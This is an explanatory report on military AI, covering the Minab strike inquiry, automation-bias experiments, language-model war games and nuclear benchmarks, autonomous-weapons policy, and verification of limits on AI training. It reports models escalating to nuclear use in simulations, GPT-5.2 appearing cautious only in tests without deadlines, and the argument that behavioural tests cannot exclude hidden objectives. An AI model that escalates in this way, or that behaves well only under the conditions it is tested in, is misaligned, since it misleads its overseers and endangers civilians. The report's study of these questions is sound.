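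President Trump publicly blamed Iran well before the American investigation was finished. Some Pentagon staff had known within hours that the United States was responsible, according to *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, another summary of Bloomberg's findings, published on the French site Developpez.com. The inquiry began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. The military put off a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the inquiry's findings on July 13 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By late November the Pentagon had still not released them.

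The public therefore does not know whether Maven proposed the school as a target, copied an old database entry, or only passed on a choice people had already made. It also does not know who checked the target, or for how long. Old pictures would mislead a human analyst as well as a program, so the case against Maven depends on whether someone would have used the hours it saved to look for newer ones. Newsweek also mentions ignored warnings. If that is right, the military had the information it needed to avoid the strike and failed to act on it.

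### When people trust a machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. A person may follow wrong advice, or may fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

Trusting automated systems too much and trusting them too little have both killed people. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles, together with a habit of relying on the automatic settings, contributed to three deaths. In 1988, the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

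Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. The participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, attributed to an AI program or a human analyst, that was randomly right or wrong. They could keep their answer or change it.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent among people with somewhat more and 16 percent among those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people too confident in AI, although changing an answer was sometimes right.

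Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Across all trials in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. In the trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 percent and 18 percent.

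Both groups also appear to have rejected correct advice in 44 to 45 percent of trials. This figure is probably misleading, because the researchers counted everyone who kept their original answer as rejecting the advice. The 516 cadet trials are about the number expected if every easier round with AI advice was counted. Many of the cadets counted as rejecting correct advice had probably already given the correct answer.

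The cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. The advice was equally accurate in both cases, so the cadets were responding to the description. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-judged trust, but if such a description is false in a real headquarters, it may mislead well-trained officers the most.

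The experiment has other limits. Identifying aircraft in a survey is much easier than judging an enemy's intentions, and nobody dies if the answer is wrong. It also could not measure failures to act when a machine gives no warning, such as when a system fails to flag a building as a school. Earlier research found that people make more automation errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies, so the remaining mistakes of better AI may be harder to catch.

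### Early experiments with language models

In 2023 the Pentagon tested five language models on military planning in a simulated conflict. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) studied what such models would do if they were in charge. In each simulation, a single model played the leaders of eight fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating trade deals to launching a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, including one that began without any conflict, and ran each combination ten times.

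The researchers scored the models' actions on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack. All the models escalated at first, and none showed significant de-escalation overall. In the scenario that began without conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. The four models with safety training chose nuclear actions at most about 0.2 percent of the time. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without that training, chose them about 7 percent of the time and once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for an attack.

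Rivera and colleagues had no human players, so their results cannot show that the models were more warlike than people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts, who worked in 48 teams on a fictional crisis near Taiwan between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams facing the same crisis, with 80 games for each version of the experiment.

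GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models were more likely than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let an AI weapon select targets. The president's priorities were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Adding these to GPT-3.5's instructions unexpectedly made it more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, perhaps because avoiding escalation came last.

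The models were also poor at simulating different kinds of people. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, and the simulated team members hardly disagreed. A model with this weakness would be of little use for predicting how a particular foreign leader would respond to a threat.

### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They completed 21 games, totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents,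 the program occasionally replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one and showed the change only to the player who had made the choice.

In 95 percent of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a nuclear attack on the enemy's homeland. No player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because of a simulated accident.

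GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between scenarios. Without a deadline, it was restrained and lost every game, but with one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75 percent of them. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it look very cautious. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different storylines, so the experiment cannot completely separate the two effects.

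The games also tested forecasting, one step in the chain from satellite to president. In two games, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 often made threats without carrying them out, and predicted that it would stop short of a nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 launched one on that same turn and won. In one of these games, Gemini had written that the empty threats might be hiding a real attack.

Critics blame the game's rules for much of the violence. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that aggression correlated with winning and that the accidents forced players to escalate. Payne's appendix supports the first point. The player that escalated more on a given turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Players also had no way to end a game by negotiation, so a player that conceded could expect to lose territory and get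 nothing in return.

The rules allowed restraint, and the models clearly differed in how much they showed, even if the overall level of violence came partly from the scoring. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and demonstrations, while two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by turn four and finished by turn seven. War on the Rocks calls Payne's work more carefully caveated than most headlines about it. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says nobody is letting a chatbot control missile silos, but models already advise human strategists.

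*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) later found much less escalation, using single multiple-choice questions instead of the long games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises, and eight models answered every version of each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

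Both studies tested GPT-5.2. Payne found that it used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games. Some of the gap between the studies arises because Payne counted games and the benchmark counted answers. A player with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28 percent of 16-turn games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the situation, since the model had an opponent, a score and sometimes a deadline in Payne's games but answered standalone questions in the benchmark.

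Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were unreliable. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who wanted support for a nuclear threat could often get it by asking again.

The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. Across all eight models, nuclear options made up 31 percent of recommendations to North Korea and 10 percent of those to the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' nuclear doctrines rather than bias. The language a model reasons in can matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

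A fixed set of options can hide the answer a model prefers. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. In all 14, they proposed conditional cooperation, which the original choices did not allow. Payne's players may have had a similar problem, since they could concede but could not negotiate a bargain.

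### From a game to real advice

These experiments are useful for finding failures. If a model becomes far more aggressive under a deadline in even a few games, its developer has a reason to test for that. The rates of aggression in these games are much less useful for predicting what would happen in a real crisis. A model that controls a country in a game can launch an attack, whereas an adviser has to persuade someone who may know better, have other sources and fear for their own family.

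None of the experiments tested whether experienced officials follow a language model's advice about a nuclear crisis. The West Point study measured how people respond to advice, but the advice was about aircraft shapes. A real advisory system would have secret documents, special instructions and perhaps extra training, any of which could change its answers. The strongest models available by December 2026 are also newer than any in these studies.

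Testing whether AI makes leaders more likely to start a war would require comparing officials who had an AI adviser with similar officials who did not. The experiment should include both real attacks and false alarms, because an adviser that always urged restraint would look excellent if every alarm were false.

### What changes when the state directs development

Removing a company's usage limits on a model, such as those Anthropic defended against the Pentagon, lets officials use the model for more tasks, including some that its developer thinks it does badly. Removing the limits does not by itself change the model's answers.

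Training can change the advice a model gives. The results for GPT-4-Base suggest that removing safety training could make a model much more dangerous, though that model also lacked training in following instructions, and no sensible military would deploy it. A more realistic danger is that a state would train its model to win war games. If the scoring resembled Payne's, the model would learn that concessions never improve its score. But a government could also reward a model for ending crises without war, and commercial training does not guarantee restraint, as GPT-5.2's behavior under a deadline showed.

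A state project would probably keep its test results secret. University researchers could study GPT-5.2 and Claude because anyone can pay to use them. Jensen and colleagues recommend independent tests of each system as its users have set it up, since the instructions and documents it is given may change its behaviour. Outsiders could not do this with a classified model. A rival government also could not tell whether the model was cautious, and might assume it was not.

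Officials who had spent billions on a national model would be under pressure to report success. They might test it on easy cases, describe its failures as human error, or leave them out of briefings. The Pentagon's silence about Minab shows that an armed force can withhold findings about a disastrous strike for many months, even when members of Congress ask for them, though it does not show that anyone covered up a fault in Maven.

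If several agencies depend on the same AI model, weak evidence could look strong. Suppose a president thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival is preparing to attack, and three agencies then report that it is. Each report is four times as likely if the rival is preparing to attack as if it is not. If the reports are independent, they raise the chance to about 88 percent. If all three agencies asked the same model, and any mistake it made would appear in all three reports, the reports count as one piece of evidence and the chance is only about 31 percent. A president who would strike if the chance were above 40 percent, and who did not know the agencies had used the same model, would have a reason to strike when the evidence favoured waiting.

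State direction could also improve the advice. A government has classified records of past crises, recent satellite pictures and lists of schools and hospitals that its forces must not attack, all of which a private developer usually lacks. If old images were the main cause of the Minab strike, better data might have prevented it, but only if somebody had kept the lists up to date.

A government could also run better tests by having hundreds of serving officers and diplomats work through the same crises with and without AI advice, using the procedures they would follow in a real one. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with their models' answers, but a defence ministry could collect them. It could also study real accidents and near misses that no company would hear about. Training may help too. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, although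 the experiment cannot prove that their training was the reason.

The ministry would learn more from such tests if it assigned them to an agency that neither built the model nor depended on it. It could also require models from two developers to examine any warning of an attack. Their mistakes might still overlap, because developers train on much of the same text, but using two models would be a better check than asking one model twice. A country that had merged its laboratories into a single project would have much more trouble finding a second developer's model.

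## How much autonomy weapons and defence systems should have

When AI advises a commander, a person still formally decides whether to fire, but some weapons can already choose a target and attack it without a person deciding. How much autonomy is safe depends partly on how long a person would have to decide, which ranges from seconds to perhaps 15 minutes.

### Degrees of autonomy

A weapon has a human in the loop if it attacks only targets that a person has selected or approved. With a human on the loop, the weapon chooses and attacks targets itself while a person supervises and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon needs no supervisor. The Pentagon classes weapons as semi-autonomous, operator-supervised or autonomous, and these terms match the "loop" terms only roughly, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

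Missile defence leaves the least time for human approval. A missile skimming the sea might appear on a ship's radar 27 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second it would arrive in 90 seconds, and at 900 metres a second in 30. An officer who needed ten seconds to approve each interception could approve at most nine for the slower missiles or three for the faster ones. If the enemy fired 20 at once, most would get through. A supervising officer could instead let the system fire without approval and spend the time looking for a reason to stop it, such as an airliner nearby.

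With a drone swarm, the time an operator has to assess each target depends on the number of drones and on the radio link. If 50 drones find 50 possible targets in ten minutes, a single operator has 12 seconds for each. If the enemy jams the link, the operator cannot intervene.

A leader deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons might have 15 minutes, or much less if the attacking missiles come from a submarine near the coast. That is still far longer than the ship's officer has, and the leader has only one decision to make.

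| | Time to decide | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship under missile attack | 30 to 90 seconds for the whole salvo | Officer approves each interception | System fires unless the officer stops it | System fires unsupervised |
| Swarm of 50 drones | 12 seconds per target, or none under jamming | Operator approves each target | Drones attack unless the operator calls them off | Drones search an area and attack whatever fits a description |
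| Nuclear launch | About 15 minutes or less | Leader gives the order | Computer launches unless the leader cancels | Computer launches when sensors report an attack |

Fully autonomous weapons have existed since at least the early 1990s, when Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars by itself. Ukrainian intelligence describes the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator.

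### The case for more autonomy

Speed and saturation attacks are the best arguments for autonomy, as the missile example shows, but they justify only a narrow kind of autonomy. The ship's system fires at objects that are already approaching, whereas an attacker usually chooses when to strike and can take longer to decide. Even a defensive system can fire at the wrong target, as happened in 2003 when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft and killed their crews.

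Jamming is also a reason to give attacking weapons more autonomy. Opponents reply that a person can choose the target before the link fails, and the drone then only has to follow that target. Ukraine did something like this in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the final targets, and the drones could adjust their course and continue if they lost the signal.

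That solution works for parked bombers but less well for moving forces. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones search for them one by one, it is no longer clear that a person selected the targets. The commander can limit the search to a small area and a few minutes, but this lets some tanks escape.

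Autonomous weapons could also keep soldiers out of danger, but remote control already does much of this, and autonomy mainly reduces the number of operators. Losing a machine instead of a crew may make a crisis easier to settle. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate. But an Iranian commander said his forces had deliberately spared a crewed American aircraft nearby. The absence of a crew may therefore have made Iran more likely to attack, as well as making American retaliation less likely.

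Finally, a government may fear that a rival will gain an advantage by using autonomous weapons first. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) claims that competitors already use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but gives no examples. A state can often respond with better defences and radio links that are harder to jam, without building similar weapons itself. This works less well in a war like Ukraine's, where jamming is so common that a drone that needs its operator may never reach the target.

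### The case for limits

Software can be more accurate than a person and still cause more harm. Suppose an operator misidentifies 2 percent of targets and approves ten attacks a day, while an autonomous system misidentifies 1 percent and carries out 500. On average, the operator would make one mistake every five days, and the system would make five a day.

Supporters can answer that engineers find faults in testing and correct them in every weapon at once, whereas new recruits repeat old mistakes. If the operators would have carried out the same 500 attacks anyway, the system would prevent five mistakes a day. The argument therefore depends on whether autonomy replaces human decisions or allows many more attacks. Armed forces buy these systems largely for their speed and low cost, so they seem likely to carry out many more attacks.

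A second objection is that nobody may be accountable for a mistake. The usual answer is that the commander who launches a weapon is responsible for what it does. That is fair if the commander was careless, but war crimes generally require intent or recklessness, and a commander who used a tested system as instructed may have shown neither. The same may be true of its programmers. A conventional missile can also go astray without anyone having committed a crime, and the state still has to answer for it, but conventional missiles do not select their own targets as autonomous weapons do.

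Humanitarian law requires armed forces to distinguish fighters from civilians, to spare people who surrender, and to call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. Recognising a tank in camera images is much easier than recognising that its crew is trying to surrender. Defenders of autonomy reply that a commander can make the legal judgement in advance, and that a machine does not shoot out of fear or revenge. This argument is convincing on the open sea, where there are few civilians, but in a city the facts that justified the attack may change between launch and impact.

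Autonomy can also take away the time that governments need to stop an accidental clash from escalating. But a good autonomous defence can give a commander more time, because a captain who trusts the ship's defences has less reason to fire first.

Autonomous defences are most useful for stability when they reduce the damage from a surprise attack but do little against retaliation. Suppose a state would lose 40 by striking first, 100 by being attacked, and nothing if neither happened. It would expect to lose less by striking first if the chance of being attacked were above 40 percent, which is Ellsberg's threshold. If automated defences cut the loss from being attacked to 60, the threshold rises to 67 percent. But if they also protect the state from retaliation after its own first strike, and cut that loss from 40 to 24, the threshold falls back to 40 percent. Autonomous weapons that hunt for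 a rival's launchers do not improve stability in this way.

### American rules

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase is deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the setting. A commander might exercise such judgement by deciding where and when to release a weapon, without approving each target. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 version did neither.

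Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the armed forces receive it. The weapon must work against an enemy that takes countermeasures and stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or get an operator's input. A substantial change to its algorithms, mission or targets requires a new review.

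Supervised systems that protect bases and crewed ships from sudden or saturation attacks are exempt from this review if they target objects rather than people. This exemption largely covers the cases where the argument for autonomy is strongest. The directive leaves a much wider gap by excluding cyber weapons, even though machines are likely to act fastest in cyberspace. Human Rights Watch (2023) adds that the directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has helped carry out drone strikes, and wants the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to report waivers to Congress and explain them.

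Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise offensive fully autonomous weapons, and knows of no report to the contrary. The Pentagon has not said so directly, and it is developing armed autonomous jet skis under Project Whiplash.

On June 5, 2026, Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline fell on September 3, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy previously had no fixed revision schedule. Annual reviews could keep the rules up to date with the technology, but they would also make it harder for a rival to rely on those rules, since a limit in force one year might be removed the next.

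The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. Supervising a system, or even being able to change its software after an attack, could satisfy that definition. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or alter a military AI system without the government's approval. This would prevent a developer from enforcing limits like Anthropic's by technical means, and leave the government as the only judge of how much autonomy to allow.

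Some members of Congress want firmer rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft of the 2027 defence act that would write into law the directive's standard of human judgement and its reviews. Operators would need a way to intervene or end an attack. The Pentagon would have to store the data and logic behind each choice of target, and record failures and near misses. However, the bill would give much of the testing work to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

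The House version of the act was looser than the Senate's and left more to the Pentagon. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on December 8. The Senate's stricter rules will bind the Pentagon only if the final act includes them. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth proposed at the start of October. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on the next steps.

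### China's position and the UN talks

China supports a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. In a working paper for the UN talks in 2022, it listed five characteristics:

- The weapon is lethal.
- It acts without human control throughout its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It can learn by itself and expand its abilities beyond what people expected.

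On the usual reading, a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, so a working off switch would make it acceptable. Few armed forces would want a weapon they could not stop or aim, so a ban based on this definition would restrict China very little. A Chinese government paper of November 2025 went further and called for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control, but that phrase leaves the meaning of control open.

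The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. States first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons there in 2013. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

The convention's Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026 was supposed to decide what came next. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the two countries weakened the text over the following days. By two o'clock on Saturday morning, the other states had given up their demand for a binding result. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were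 gone from the text by half past three.

States eventually agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding its content or legal force. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to American and Russian opposition. Løvold, who favours binding rules, thinks states will now have to pursue them elsewhere. Governments did this with landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. Those treaties helped stigmatise the weapons, but the United States, Russia and China did not join them. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could protect many civilians and still do little to reduce the danger of war between the great powers.

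Voluntary agreements have not closed the gap. At the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a declaration with 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons. The United States and China both declined to endorse it. The United States had endorsed the previous summit's document in 2024, so support had shrunk even for non-binding commitments.

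### Nuclear launch

On September 26, 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to advise his superiors. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. He reported a false alarm, and he was right. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning.

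Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, but the case still shows how human judgment can help. A system programmed to trust the satellites would not have flagged a report of only five missiles as suspicious. A modern AI might well do so, but Rendall and colleagues warn that AI short of superintelligence could miss other things that people grasp intuitively, and that an adversary could manipulate it.

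An automatic nuclear launch system would also need an extremely low error rate. Suppose each of nine nuclear-armed states relied on a system that would launch by mistake once in 1,000 years on average. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be about 36 percent. No state could test its system long enough to confirm even that rate.

The Soviet Perimeter system, in service from about 1985, came closer to automation than anything the United States is known to have built. According to former Soviet officers, leaders would switch the system on in a crisis, and sensors would then look for the light, shock waves and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If the sensors detected these signs and the links to the high command had failed, officers in a deep bunker would gain authority to fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch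 orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers considered a version without the officers, but the leadership rejected it.

Perimeter gave Soviet leaders less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, because they knew that retaliation would follow even if they died. The American strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States should consider something similar because new weapons were shortening its warning time. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter an enemy who did not know it existed. And if the sensors and communications had failed together, the officers would have had little evidence against which to check the system's conclusion. As Rendall and colleagues note, automated launch may appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground, which are also the states most likely to fear that AI will expose their arsenals.

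Nuclear powers have made several promises to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* compares the wording of these promises. In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

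The 2022 American promise is broader than the Biden-Xi statement. Under the promise, an AI that classified a missile launch would have to remain under human control, because it would be informing a decision about using nuclear weapons. The Biden-Xi statement would allow software to run the whole warning system as long as a person gave the final order. That statement mattered mainly because China joined it. The Trump administration repeated the American promise in May 2026, and Russia stated that human judgement plays "a decisive role".

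American law sets a policy that AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear order. The Senate's draft for 2027 would go further by prohibiting AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A separate bill proposed by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit AI from choosing nuclear targets, but the Senate's draft would not.

SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that states still lack a shared understanding of terms such as "human in the loop" and "meaningful human control". As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks between the major nuclear powers on putting the principle of human control into practice. Its *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* calls the principle necessary but "woefully insufficient".

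### The Trump-Xi understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

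If both governments hold to it, the understanding extends the 2024 statement beyond nuclear weapons. However, Voice of America reported that it did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. In its own account, China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

Bessent's phrases also differ in scope. "Any military decisions" would include a drone's choice of target, but "major military actions" might not. Under the narrower phrase, a president's approval of an invasion could count as human involvement even if autonomous weapons then selected thousands of targets. That phrase would also exclude small clashes, though accidental escalation is most likely to begin with one. The understanding would be far more useful if the two governments agreed on specific cases, such as whether a patrol drone may fire at a crewed ship without human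 approval.

### Why human control is hard to check

Each government would also need to know whether the other was keeping its promise. Satellite photographs can show a missile silo but not whether a drone waits for permission to fire. Just Security reports that some weapons could operate autonomously and remain semi-autonomous only because of policy. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate with each other. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. Removing that step from such a drone might take only a change of settings or a software update, and the drone would look the same from outside.

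An inspector who examined the software would learn only what was installed that day, since the owner could load another version an hour later. The owner would probably refuse the inspection, because the code would reveal how to deceive the weapon. Hardware gives some evidence of whether operators approve strikes. A drone with no radio receiver cannot receive approval after launch, and an army with 10,000 drones and 50 operators is unlikely to approve every strike. But a working radio shows only that an operator could have been involved.

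Even after an attack, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a weapon acted autonomously. A 2021 UN report described forces in Libya using the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters and supply convoys without needing a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had attacked autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this and says that a person is supposed to carry out the drone's strikes.

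A person's approval may also be a weak check. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine *+972* in 2024 that they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target suggested by the Lavender system, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. By their account, officers were in the loop but left nearly all of the decision to the software. The Israeli army responded that its analysts had to examine each target independently.

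Records of approvals might not expose the problem. Suppose that software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. A hurried officer and a careful one both approve 98 percent of the correct targets, but the hurried officer approves 90 percent of the wrong ones and the careful officer only 20 percent. The careful officer therefore stops 40 mistaken attacks and the hurried one stops five, yet their overall approval rates are similar, at about 94 and 98 percent.

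An armed force can measure how well its officers check targets by including targets it knows are wrong in exercises and counting how many the officers reject. It can then give them more time, or fewer targets, until they catch most of the errors. A foreign government would have to trust the reported results.

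## Verifying limits on AI development

Limits on frontier AI training would be easier to check than promises about weapons. A drone's owner can change its settings in a minute, but training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and usually several months. Verification therefore usually starts with the chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into four questions: whether the developer did the work it declared, whether that work obeyed the rules, whether the declared data centres did anything else, and whether anyone has undeclared data centres. A government that wanted to cheat would exploit the question its rival was worst at answering, so the whole system is only about as reliable as the least reliable of the four checks.

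One study describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own: security features inside chips, taps on networks, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. According to the study, states could come to trust such a system, but only after much more research, because a capable state could probably get around the current technical layers.

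### What an agreement could limit

The most common proposal is to cap the number of operations in a training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give figures. The outright bans in those four start at thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Two of the four also cap processing speed, one at 10^19 operations per second and the other at 10^20. At the lower cap, a run of 10^27 operations would take more than three years.

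A cap on a country's total computing power is simpler to check, because inspectors can count chips without knowing what the chips are used for. But the cap would also hold back ordinary commercial services, which run on the same hardware.

Limits on capabilities address governments' concerns most directly, but they are much harder to verify. A test can prove that a model is able to help make a pathogen but not that it is unable to, since a better question might have produced a different answer. *Position* (2026), a paper on behavioural testing, argues that such tests, however well they are run, cannot support a claim that a model's catastrophic capabilities are bounded or that it has no hidden objectives. Inspectors would also need to confirm that the model they tested is the one the developer actually uses.

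Military uses are the hardest to limit. Baker and colleagues suggest restricting frontier models trained on weapons data, but they note that small models may be good enough for narrow military tasks, and most of the methods below miss small training runs. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices. Under such rules, it would also be hard to check whether a person really controls a weapon.

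### How much computing a banned run needs

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^27 operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations, so a run that reaches the limit in that time needs about 320,000 chips. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the run draws about 450 megawatts. A developer violating the ban could draw far less power by spreading the run over a longer period.

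| Training run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations in 90 days | 320,000 | 450 MW |
| 10^27 operations in one year | 79,000 | 111 MW |
| 10^27 operations in three years | 26,000 | 37 MW |
| 10^24 operations in 90 days | 320 | 0.45 MW |

A rule that limited only the size of data centres would miss long training runs in smaller ones. A rule that counted operations within a calendar year would also fail, because a developer can save a model's weights in December and resume training in January. Three runs of 4 × 10^26 operations could each stay within the limit, but if each continues from the last, the final model has been trained with 1.2 × 10^27. The rule therefore has to count all the operations used to train a model, however long training takes and however many sites or companies take part.

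Gains in efficiency make any fixed limit less effective over time. Suppose better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After three years, a model that once took 10^27 operations would take about 3.7 × 10^25, which 12,000 chips could perform in 90 days using 17 megawatts. After four years, 4,000 chips and less than 6 megawatts would be enough. The limit would permit both runs. To continue banning the same abilities, the parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would extend the rules to smaller, less visible sites. Faster chips add to the problem because fewer of them can do the same work.

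Baker and colleagues doubt any agreement could hold back a particular AI ability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against what those models can do. Limits on chip production, or on large experiments with new training methods, might give governments more time but would have considerable drawbacks.

### Tracking chips and finding hidden sites

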